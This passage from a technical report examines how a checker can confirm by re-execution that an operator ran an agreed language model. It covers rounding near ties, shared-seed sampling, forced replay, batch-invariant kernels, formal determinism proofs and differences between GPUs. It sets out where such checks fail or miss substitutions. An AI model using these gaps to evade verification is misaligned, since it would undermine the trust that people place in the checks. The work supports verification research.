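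*Beyond Reproducibility*, a January 2026 study, found that token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, although the logits behind them varied by similar amounts. The study covered four models and four types of processor, including Huawei's Ascend, with 50 runs for each set-up and exam questions in batches of 2 to 16. It compared probabilities only up to the point where a run diverged.

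The same change in logits shifts probabilities more when the top candidates are nearly tied. With only two candidates, the leader's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the difference between their logits. If the lead rises from 0 to 0.0625, the probability goes from 50 to 51.6 per cent. If it rises from 5.9 to 5.9625, the probability goes from 99.73 to 99.74 per cent. A checker can therefore judge a mismatch by the size of the lead, since rounding easily explains a different token at a near tie but not where one token was far ahead. The study covers only BF16 on single GPUs, and its variations were larger with larger batches.

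### One changed token

The model reads each chosen token at every later step. If the operator's run picks "routine" and the checker's picks "unusual", the next forward pass starts from different inputs. The model is then continuing two different sentences, and nothing makes them converge again. In the maths experiment by Du and colleagues, which stopped each text at 256 tokens, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs ended up with different lengths, in one case by 236 tokens.

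Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, on a server handling ordinary batches, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have diverged from one another later.

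Both versions of the birthplace are correct, but a checker who ran the prompt once and required identical text would have rejected an honest operator more than nine times out of ten. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical, which supports their view that changes in the batch caused the variation.

Longer texts have more places where two runs can split. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, two honest runs would agree on a 1,000-token text about 37 per cent of the time, and on a 10,000-token text about once in 22,000 attempts. Comparing whole texts therefore reveals very little, since a text from a substituted model also agrees for a while and then diverges. In either case, the only useful evidence is where the split occurs and how close the candidate tokens' scores were at that point.

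Comparing only the conclusions works for some tasks. Du and colleagues had a model with three billion weights write short programs in both formats. Only 26.2 per cent of the texts matched, but 97.6 per cent of the programs had the same pass or fail result. On 100 maths problems, the same model solved 27 in one format and 28 in the other, but 19 problems changed between right and wrong. Two honest runs of an AI verifier could likewise end in different verdicts on a close case. If both answer NO, that is weak evidence that the operator ran the agreed model, since many other models would also have answered NO.

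### More precise numbers

Ties and swaps are rarer when the steps between numbers are smaller. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One was a seven-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. On a set of maths problems, over 90 per cent of its answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. On a small set of harder competition problems, its BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero.

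In one of their examples, a BF16 run of the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run the two were almost equal, at 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, and the model wrote "have". In the first run "know" led by 0.125 logits, which is a single BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged, and memory use was 34 per cent lower than with full FP32. Zhu and colleagues report a much larger slowdown for FP32, at 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per output token depending on the GPU and the model, because the fast matrix circuits accept only 16-bit inputs. Their own method emulates FP32 on those circuits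 and takes 70 to 120 per cent longer than ordinary inference.

FP32 would help a checker only if the operator had used it too. When Du and colleagues ran the same BF16 weights with BF16 arithmetic and then with FP32 arithmetic, only 42 per cent of the texts matched. The FP32 run was closer to the exact result, but a checker needs to reproduce the operator's result. Even when both sides use FP32, 2.2 per cent of texts still differ, so a checker that required identical texts would accuse some honest operators.

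### Sampling with a shared seed

All these examples use greedy decoding, but most services draw tokens at random, using a seed that the operator can share with the checker. Many inference programs, including vLLM, use the Gumbel-Max method, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, build on for checking inference. The software adds random noise to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

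chosen token = the i that maximises ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is noise from the Gumbel distribution. The software computes gᵢ as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the method picks each token with exactly its intended probability. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the method becomes greedy decoding.

Take three candidate tokens at temperature 1, with draws of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50.

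| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "routine" | 2.0 | 54.7% | −0.186 | 1.814 |
| "normal" | 1.5 | 33.1% | 0.672 | 2.172 |
| "unusual" | 0.5 | 12.2% | 0.367 | 0.867 |

The software picks "normal". A checker with the same seed generates the same noise, so if rounding changes the first two logits to 2.01 and 1.49, the totals become 1.824 and 2.162, and the checker also picks "normal". With independent noise, they would pick the same token only about 42 per cent of the time. Random sampling therefore doesn't prevent checking by re-execution when the seed is shared. Rounding can still change the token, but only when the two highest totals are nearly tied, as in greedy decoding.

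The checker needs to know the sampling method as well as the seed, because the same seed can produce different tokens under different methods. Hugging Face Transformers, for example, draws a single random number and picks the token whose interval of the cumulative probability contains it. The parties should also fix the seed before the run. Otherwise the operator could try many seeds and report the text it liked best.

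### Forced replay

Forced replay keeps one changed token from spoiling the rest of the comparison, because the checker works through the operator's text instead of generating its own.

1. The checker feeds the prompt and the complete reported text into the reference implementation.
2. At each position, the model computes logits for the next token from the reported tokens before it, even where the checker's own run would have chosen differently.
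3. The checker adds the shared noise for that position, or none at temperature zero, and compares the winning token with the reported one.

Suppose an operator reported one of the eight Feynman texts with "New York City", and the checker's model predicts "Queens" at token 103. The checker records one mismatch there. For token 104, it gives its model the operator's text rather than the model's own choice, so the remaining 897 positions are still usable as evidence. Small rounding errors carry over from one position to the next through the keys and values, but the checker's different word does not. Karvonen and colleagues, who score the mismatches that remain, found that over 98 per cent of tokens match between an honest operator and a checker.

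Forced replay also takes less compute time than generating the text again, because a single prefill pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode.

The checker's shortcut of processing the whole text at once is also the method's main weakness. When the operator computed the 1,000th token of a text, it had 999 tokens in the cache and one new row to process. The checker starts with an empty cache and processes all 1,000 rows together, which can change the kernels and the order of addition. An honest operator and a checker with identical GPUs and software can therefore still get different logits. The difference can be enough to flip a near tie and to make a bit-exact comparison of activations fail.

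The checker could instead replay the text in decode, as Cankaya did, but it would lose the speed of prefill and still need the operator's record of batch sizes to match every bit. Some newer systems avoid this by making prefill and decode add numbers in the same order.

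## Making results independent of the batch

A server can process many requests together and still return the same bits for a given request every time, as long as the other requests never change the order in which it adds that request's numbers. Thinking Machines published kernels with this property in September 2025, and within a year vLLM and SGLang each offered a mode that uses such kernels. Other engineers kept the ordinary fast kernels and controlled the shapes of the matrices that reach them. Every approach slows the server down, and most published measurements of the slowdown come from people proposing a competing method.

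### Building the kernels

A batch-invariant kernel gives a row the same result at every batch size, so the batch size must never affect the order of the additions behind any output number. The order can depend on other things, such as the length of the vector, which the model's design fixes. For example, a kernel can add 4,096 numbers in one pattern and 8,192 in another.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make independent of batch size. The kernel gives each row to one core, which adds up all the squares in that row. If there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows in turn. If there are fewer, some cores stay idle, because the kernel doesn't split rows. Thinking Machines accept this because a small batch finishes quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every row in the same way at every batch size, which speeds up small batches and slows down large ones. Either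 method allows checking by re-execution, because each adds up a row in the same order at every batch size.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) timed two invariant versions of RMSNorm against SGLang's default kernel. Thinking Machines' version was up to 50 per cent slower, and a Python version that SGLang uses was up to seven times slower. But normalisation adds little to the total time. Zhao and colleagues found that in one decode pass of Qwen3-235B, invariant RMSNorm added 0.20 milliseconds, while each of four groups of matrix multiplications added 8.6 to 19.2 milliseconds.

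For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compile one configuration, with one tile size and one instruction for the chip's matrix circuits, and use it for every shape. They also never split K. These choices slow small batches the most. For example, with tiles of 128 × 128, a decode batch of 32 requests and an output 4,096 numbers wide fills only a quarter of each of 32 tiles, so fewer than a quarter of an H100's 132 cores have work. With 512 rows there would be 128 tiles, enough for nearly every core. A narrower output would lose more speed, but the width is usually that of the model, which is in the thousands.

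Attention is harder because servers split the same text in different ways, and each token must get the same result whether it is processed in prefill or in decode. This requires changes to the server as well as the kernel.

1. The server writes the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always reads one continuous list, whether or not the tokens were already in the cache.
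2. The kernel divides the list into parts of a fixed size, instead of choosing the size according to how busy the GPU is. A list of 1,000 tokens always gives parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232.
3. The scheduler cuts long prompts only at multiples of the part size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a 2025 post about SGLang's deterministic mode, gives the example of two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass and a part size of 2,048. By default, the scheduler fills the pass with the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt determines where it cuts the second. In deterministic mode it takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next pass.

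The mode can also use FlashAttention 3 (FA3), an existing attention library. With FA3 it does not split the list, which is slow for long texts in small batches. When Zhao and colleagues turned off splitting during decode in vLLM, its speed fell by 15 to 41 per cent on prompts of varied lengths and by 1 to 9 per cent on prompts of similar lengths.

### Published costs

Figures for how much batch invariance slows computation range from about 20 per cent to far more than 60 per cent, partly because they measure different things. Some are for a single matrix multiplication and others for a whole server. Some are increases in running time and others are losses in throughput (tokens per second).

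For matrix multiplication alone, Thinking Machines reported a loss of about 20 per cent against cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues tested Thinking Machines' kernel on an H100, using a matrix shape from Llama 3.1 8B, and measured 194 trillion operations per second against 527 for cuBLAS, a loss of 63 per cent. They attribute the gap to the kernel not using split-K or some newer features of the chip. Matrix shape probably explains some of the difference between the two figures. Zhao and colleagues found that the penalty grew with the number of products in each sum, up to a factor of 36, and shrank when the output was wider. The Llama multiplication that Gond and colleagues tested has more than 14,000 products in each sum.

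The whole-server measurements are as follows.

| Measured by | Software and model | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM with their kernels, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1,000 requests with about 100 output tokens each | 62% more time (42 seconds against 26) |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and as many out | 24% to 55% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang 0.5.3rc0, Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | eight workloads of 4,096 requests | 24% to 36% less throughput |
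| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0, three large models | six workloads of 300 requests | up to 74% less throughput |

Thinking Machines' first version, which they had made little effort to optimise, took 55 seconds, more than twice as long as ordinary vLLM. A better attention kernel cut the time to 42 seconds.

Converting throughput into time makes the rows easier to compare. Losing 24 to 36 per cent of throughput means taking 32 to 56 per cent more time, which is close to the 62 per cent more time in the other measurement of SGLang, although the two used different models and GPUs. The 74 per cent loss in vLLM means that the work took almost four times as long. Zhao and colleagues also found that the time for one decode step with 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. They were presenting a faster alternative, but another comparison, on a single H200, also found vLLM's invariant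 modes slower than SGLang's.

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable results. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. According to LMSYS, the developers of the deterministic mode recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown would noticeably raise a commercial service's electricity bill, but it would probably matter little to two states that put a few questions a month to an agreed model.

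### DeepSeek-V4's two attention kernels

The Chinese developer DeepSeek wanted its models to compute the same bits in training and in use, which helps engineers find faults and keeps later training consistent. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for this purpose, including a way to recover the speed lost when the attention computation is not split.

A GPU starts its work in waves that fill the cores. If each core handles one text and there are 133 texts for 132 cores, the last text needs its own wave, which leaves 131 cores idle. Splitting that text among the idle cores would finish it sooner but would normally change the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add the numbers in the same order. One keeps each text on a single core and handles the full waves. The other finishes the last, partly filled wave sooner by spreading each text over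 several cores, which exchange data through fast shared memory. A text gets the same bits from either kernel, so the software can choose between them according to load.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases. DeepSeek calls the overhead of invariant decoding "negligible" and says that its matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major scenarios, but it gives no timings with these claims. The design shows that a kernel can adapt to the batch without changing its results if its developers control the order of addition on every path.

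### Kernels written by AI agents

Invariant kernels take specialist work, and developers increasingly use AI agents to write kernels. These agents usually aim for speed, and their tests accept a kernel if its output is close enough to a reference. *God Does Not Play Dice*, dated October 2026, examined 131 agent-written kernels that developers had released. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those violated it.

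One attention kernel in the study computed the number of parts directly from the batch size. If each request has 100 pages (blocks of cache entries) of cached text, the kernel's formula gives 64 parts for a request on its own and 17 for each request in a batch of four. Both results would be close to the reference, so the usual test would pass.

The same work introduces BIEvolve, a set of checks for existing agents. A new kernel must pass three stages before the agent may measure the kernel's speed.

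1. A program reads the source code and looks for any path by which the batch size could affect a protected setting, such as the number of parts in a sum.
2. The agent's ordinary test compares the kernel's output with the reference.
3. A further test runs one sample in batches of different sizes and requires identical bits each time.

When a kernel fails the first or third stage, BIEvolve sends the agent a description of the failure, and the agent tries again. Across three agent systems, all using Gemini 3.7 Flash, the share of correct kernels with no confirmed violation rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent. The new kernels kept 91.8 per cent of the average speedup. The share rose from 48.6 to 89.2 per cent for the weakest system and from 78.4 to 89.2 per cent for the strongest.

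Both kinds of check were necessary. On 200 kernels already known to be faulty or fault-free, reading the code found 83 per cent of the violations, running the kernels found 55 per cent, and doing both found 92 per cent. Some violations would therefore still go undetected under an agreement that permits kernels written by agents, and the experiments did not measure how often these change a model's text.

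### Fixed shapes with fast kernels

Most ordinary kernels are already position-invariant. Zhao and colleagues rely on this property in their system CoRun, which leaves nearly all kernels unchanged and always runs each request with the same shapes.

During prefill, CoRun processes one prompt at a time, so the shape depends only on that prompt. During decode, it always runs a batch of 256 rows and fills the unused ones with dummy tokens. Fixed shapes do not make split-KV attention or ring all-reduce independent of the batch, so CoRun does not split attention in decode and adds across GPUs in a fixed tree. It also ties each random generator to a request instead of a row, because a request may move to another row when other requests finish.

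Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee as an equation:

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

Here Y is the output text, x the prompt and s the seed. C is the set of other requests, p the position in the batch and a the order of arrival. The marked letters stand for any other values of C, p and a. The equation means that the prompt and the seed alone determine the text.

Each request's prefill runs alone, so two runs of the same request start with identical logits and an identical cache. If the runs are identical up to some token, the next decode step has the same shape in both, and the request's position in the batch does not affect the result. Both runs then compute the same logits and cache entries, use the same random number, and pick the same token. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

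Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on three large models, first individually and then together, and all the tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly. Comparing only the text would have been a weak test, because each output had at most eight tokens and the thousand answers about Feynman agreed for 102. Log-probabilities are much less likely to match exactly by chance.

CoRun ran the decode step in 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for ordinary kernels and 88.4 for invariant ones. Its throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than that of vLLM's invariant mode, depending on the model and workload. It performs poorly when the server is nearly empty, because it computes all the dummy rows even for a single request. With one active request, it was slower than the invariant mode once the fixed batch exceeded 64 rows. The operator also has to choose the batch size in advance, and long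 prompts delay the requests behind them because prompts go through prefill one at a time.

### Replay and rollback

The system of Gond and colleagues, LLM-42, lets the server decode in ordinary changing batches and corrects the results afterwards. This works because rounding rarely changes any particular token, and the damage comes from continuing after a change. The server repeatedly applies a form of forced replay to its own output:

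1. It processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, which makes the first output token repeatable.
2. It decodes the next few tokens, say three, at full speed in whatever batch is running.
3. It feeds the first token and these three through the model again in one pass of a fixed shape. Since most kernels give the same results for the same shape, this pass is repeatable.
4. If the replay predicts the same three tokens, the server accepts them, along with a fourth that the replay has produced. If the second token differs, the server keeps the first, takes the replay's version of the second and discards the third.
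5. It overwrites the cache entries from fast decoding with those from the replay, because matching tokens can still have slightly different keys and values behind them.

Users receive a token only after the replay has confirmed it. Every replay yields at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck.

Short replay windows use the GPU poorly, and long ones waste more work when an early token turns out wrong. In a test with 4,096 requests, the server recomputed 6.8 per cent of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4 per cent with 256-token windows. Gond and colleagues largely avoid both problems by replaying short windows from several requests together, for instance 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

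LLM-42 slows the server only slightly when few requests need repeatable results. When one request in eleven needed them, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in ordinary operation and about 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request needed them, LLM-42 was still faster than the deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6 per cent slower in the other.

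Zhao and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested LLM-42. With windows of 64 tokens, the server rejected 18 per cent of its fast tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24 per cent on Qwen3-32B and 45 per cent on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a tiny difference in the router can send a token to different experts, so that the two passes then perform different computations. When all requests needed repeatable results, LLM-42 was slower than both CoRun and the invariant kernels. They attribute this to the number of replays, since four of every 256 concurrent requests are ready for a replay at each step.

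Each group's measurements favour its own system, but differences in test conditions explain much of the disagreement. Gond and colleagues found that recomputation rises when batch sizes fluctuate. Their main speed tests used one model with eight billion weights. An AI verifier would need every answer to be repeatable, and LLM-42 is least suited to that case. LLM-42 also can't reuse its cache between turns of a conversation, because its prefill and decode add numbers in different orders.

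### A definition of deterministic inference

The systems so far offer slightly different guarantees. Some cover only the batch size, and others also cover prompt chunks or reuse of the cache. *Vosti*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Duke University, defines the guarantee for a whole server. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state must get bitwise identical logits and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach, whatever else the server is doing.

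The formal version starts from a configuration W, which includes the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects values. At each step i, the server produces an output map Oᵢ, which gives some requests a record (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the logits and y the token. A run is the sequence T = (O₁, …, Oₙ). The view of a request r, written view_r(T), is the sequence of r's records in order, omitting steps in which r received nothing.

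A server is deterministic if the following holds for every two runs T₁ and T₂ with the same W, and for every new request r₁ in T₁ and r₂ in T₂:

if prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler₀(r₁) = sampler₀(r₂),
then view_r₁(T₁) ≼ view_r₂(T₂) or view_r₂(T₂) ≼ view_r₁(T₁)

The symbol ≼ means "is a beginning of". If one run has produced three tokens and the other five, the first run's three records must equal the first three records of the other. The definition must allow different lengths because a run may stop before it finishes a request.

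The definition does not require the server to finish or even start a request, or to give correct answers. The Duke researchers point out that a server whose logits are always zero would satisfy it. Agreement between the operator and the checker therefore shows that they ran the same computation, but the two states still need a reference implementation that they trust to compute the agreed model.

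### Testing the production modes

*Vosti* tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 against the definition on an H200, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in BF16. Every comparison required the complete list of logits to match in every bit. There were four kinds of test:

- Batch: a prompt alone and in batches of two, four and eight, in different orders.
- Chunks: a prompt in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens and in one piece.
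- Prefill and decode: the logits from generating a text token by token, and those from feeding the same text back in prefill.
- Cache reuse: a prompt from scratch and after another request had left part of it in the cache.

Each server ran in its default and deterministic modes. The deterministic modes ran with FA3 and with attention kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. The table gives the number of matching pairs.

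| Model | Software and mode | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM default | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| | vLLM invariant, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| | vLLM invariant, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| | SGLang default | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| | SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
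| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| | vLLM invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| | vLLM invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| | SGLang default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| | SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four deterministic set-ups matched every time on Llama, but all four failed in every kind of test on Gemma. An operator who checked its server only with Llama could promise repeatable results in good faith and then fail to deliver them after switching models.

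The prefill and decode column matters most for re-execution because forced replay usually runs in prefill. With SGLang's deterministic Triton kernels, only three of 384 pairs matched on either model, fewer than in the default mode.

The Duke researchers traced some of the mismatches to three causes. In some layers of Gemma, each token can use only a limited window of recent text. Whether FA3 masks out older text depends on the longest text in the whole batch, and this also affects how FA3 divides the work, so a long text in one request can change another request's result. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms in prefill and decode, so fixing the size of the parts does not make their results equal. In vLLM's Triton kernel, a fully masked block of tokens could still change a running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which affected later rounding.

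These tests were deliberately hard, using prompts of random tokens with lengths close to the boundaries where kernels change behaviour. Logits can also differ without changing any token, so the mismatches are compatible with the results that LMSYS reported for SGLang's deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B. In that mode, 50 trials of each prompt gave a single distinct output with all three attention options, compared with up to 18 in normal mode. A checker who compares hashes of logits would see most of the mismatches that the Duke test found, but one who compares only text might never notice them.

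### Proving a server deterministic

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try, so the researchers built their own server, also called Vosti, and proved that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. It selects its kernels and tile sizes once, when it loads the model, and never changes them as server load changes. It reuses a cached page only after checking that the exact tokens match, because different texts could in principle share a hash. It never reuses a page in the same step that computes it.

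The proof has two parts. One covers the engine, which is the software that schedules requests and manages the cache. It treats each kernel as an unknown function whose result for a request depends only on that request's input. Under this assumption, a tool called Verus checks that after every step

logits = Forward(W, history)

where the history is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and Forward gives the logits from computing that history with an empty cache. Most of the work lies in showing that every cache entry in use equals, bit for bit, what the server would get by recomputing its text from the start. If this is true before a step, it is still true after the step, whether the server has added entries, shared them between users or evicted some. A request that finds its prompt half-finished in the cache thus continues from the same numbers as one that starts from nothing.

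The other part justifies the assumption about the kernels. An analysis program compares two calls of the same kernel, such as one with 64 rows and one with a single row, and checks that both apply the same operations to the selected row in the same order. For attention, it also compares prefill with decode. The longer pass may run through extra blocks that contain only later tokens, which must not affect the current token. The program must check that these blocks leave the running totals completely unchanged. vLLM's Triton kernel violated this condition.

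*Vosti* assumes, without checking, that the compiler that turns Triton code into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, and the translation between the two parts of the proof are all correct. The analysis of attention also assumes that no value has overflowed to infinity, and the server does not test for this while running. The researchers support the assumptions about compiled kernels with tests. Their server's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, including all 784 for each of the two models in the table.

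Verifying the engine takes about 53 seconds on a machine with 64 processor cores, and the source code is public. A suspicious state could therefore check the proof instead of trusting whoever wrote the server. It would still have to confirm that the rival's machine runs that code. The engine's 14,043 lines of code needed 64,952 lines of proof, which suggests that extending the method would take considerable work. Vosti runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so it cannot run the largest current models.

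On an H200, Vosti decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's invariant modes, but its prefill was slower than vLLM's and SGLang's. In a simulated coding session with long reused prompts and 768 new tokens per turn, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's invariant modes. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both servers' defaults. Part of its lead over vLLM comes from smaller tiles, which speed up decode but slow down prefill.

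### One configuration at a time

Every guarantee in this section holds only within a single configuration. Vosti's definition expresses this limit through W, and *Vosti* makes no claim of agreement across number formats, kernel settings, compiler versions or types of GPU. The CoRun equation likewise assumes the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs sharing each matrix. Invariant kernels remove the effect of the batch but not the effects of the chip and the software version.

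The number of GPUs can also affect results, even on identical hardware. LMSYS reported that SGLang's mode gave repeatable results when each matrix was on one GPU or split across two, since there is then only one way to add the partial sums. Larger groups needed new software for adding across GPUs.

The two states could satisfy these conditions by specifying the model, GPU product, number of GPUs, software versions and kernels in their agreement. If they also used a batch-invariant server, they would not need to record every batch. But the second state would have to buy the same GPUs as the first, and keep them and the old software running for as long as it might want to check an old report. If it re-ran the model on a newer chip, its output could again differ from an honest page of findings after two sentences.

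## Exact agreement between different processors

Suppose the first state produced its page of findings on H100s and the second state owns only A100s. Even if both use the same weights, software and batch size, their pages can differ, because the chips add numbers in different ways that no software setting can change. To get around this, engineers have tried requiring everyone to use one type of GPU, rewriting the operations so that any processor gets the same result, imitating the operator's GPU in software, and replacing floating-point sums with integer ones.

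### How an A100 adds

Most matrix arithmetic on a GPU runs on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices and add up the products. For each output number, one A100 instruction adds 16 products to a running total in FP32. Software decides which products go into each instruction and the order in which the instructions run, but the circuit fixes the order of addition within each instruction.

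Cankaya describes this circuit using models by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues, who had worked out the arithmetic of several chips. The A100 adds the first eight products to the running total in one fused step, then adds the other eight to the result in a second. Each fused step works as follows.

1. The circuit multiplies each pair of numbers exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the running total and the eight products.
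3. It shifts the other numbers to match that exponent, much as one lines up decimal points before adding on paper. The shifted numbers go into a window 26 bits wide, and any bits that fall off the end are lost.
4. It adds the contents of the window as integers, which is exact.
5. It cuts the result down to FP32, again dropping the surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

A program on an ordinary processor would typically add the products one at a time and round to the nearest representable number after each addition. Even if it added them in the same order as the A100, it could get different bits.

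The size of the running total also matters, because a large total shifts the window and drops more of the next products' low bits. A sum of 4,096 products takes 512 fused steps, each starting from the previous step's total, so the checker has to reproduce the whole sequence.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found in *Hawkeye* that the H100's tensor cores instead add the running total and all 16 products in a single step, with one more bit of precision. For example, a machine might keep three significant decimal digits and drop the rest. The first product is 1000, the second is −1000, the ninth is 4 and the others are zero.

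- A100 order: the first step gives 1000 − 1000 = 0, and the second step gives 0 + 4 = 4.
- H100 order: all the products share one window, which the 1000 sets. The 4 is too small for that window, so the total is 0.

The real chips keep many more digits, but the recovered arithmetic implies that they would also disagree when adding products equal to 1, −1 and 2⁻³⁰ (about a billionth). The A100 would return 2⁻³⁰ and the H100 would return zero.

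Besides tensor cores, special function units cause disagreement between processors. GPUs use them to compute the square roots needed for normalisation and the exponentials needed for attention, by looking up approximate values in tables built into the chip. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies correctly rounded results for addition and multiplication but lets manufacturers approximate functions such as the exponential. Cankaya found that special function units give the same results on every run, but that these differ from the correctly rounded values by up to two units in the last digit. The tables differ between chip generations. Software also encodes each token's position in the text with sines and cosines, and NVIDIA's library computes some of these differently from the libraries that ordinary processors use.

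Matching tensor cores may not be enough for exact agreement either. Badash and colleagues found that the Lovelace generation, which includes the L40S, adds in the same pattern as the A100. But Cankaya measured a distance of 0.450 between the activations of an A100 and an L40S, not much less than the 0.526 between an A100 and an H100. The lookup tables may account for part of the A100–L40S distance, and the matrix library may pick different kernels for the two chips.

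### Requiring one type of GPU

The simplest remedy is to make everyone use the same type of chip. *EigenAI* describes a service in which each request specifies a GPU type, and anyone who re-runs the request must use that type. The request also fixes the driver version, the decoding settings, the seed and the container (a packaged copy of the software, identified by its hash). The service's own matrix kernels always assign the same part of the output to the same group of threads, add partial results in a fixed binary tree, and never use atomic adds.

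The developers ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens for each run. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. *EigenAI* attributes such differences mainly to software scheduling, but measurements by Badash and colleagues show that the adding circuits themselves differ.

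The developers report that the kernels reach 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS on chips of the H100's generation, whereas Gond and colleagues measured a 63 per cent loss for Thinking Machines' kernel. The developers' figure comes only from their own test and needs independent confirmation.

Their tests also revealed mismatches caused by faulty memory. Operators must now turn on error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits. Two states that treat every mismatch as cheating would need the same rule, since they could otherwise mistake a failing memory chip for cheating.

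The service handles disputes with money. An operator puts down a deposit, encrypts each request and answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt. For a fixed period anyone may demand a re-run. A committee then repeats the computation inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that run only approved software, and votes on whether the bytes match. Unless two thirds of the committee confirm the answer, the operator loses its deposit. If G is the gain from cheating, S the deposit and π the chance of a challenge, a cheat can expect to make

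(1 − π)G − πS

If the deposit is ten times the gain from cheating, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds one in eleven. This works for trading bots and betting markets, which are among the developers' intended uses, but less well between rival states. No deposit is likely to outweigh the value of a secret weapons programme, and the vote assumes that honest members control at least two thirds of the money at stake.

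### Fixing the order everywhere

Parties using different chips can agree on the order of every addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that fixes this order. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps spreads the rows and columns of the output over as many threads as the chip has, but adds the products for each output number one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, so their results don't depend on the chip's tables. In a public demonstration, some Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU.

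This slows the computation, because threads that could have shared a long sum stay idle. For 256 × 256 matrices, RepOps takes about three times as long as the ordinary library. For large matrices, the extra time falls to about 35 per cent on a T4, a small data-centre GPU, and to between 60 and 70 per cent on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. The next table gives the extra time for running whole models.

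| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

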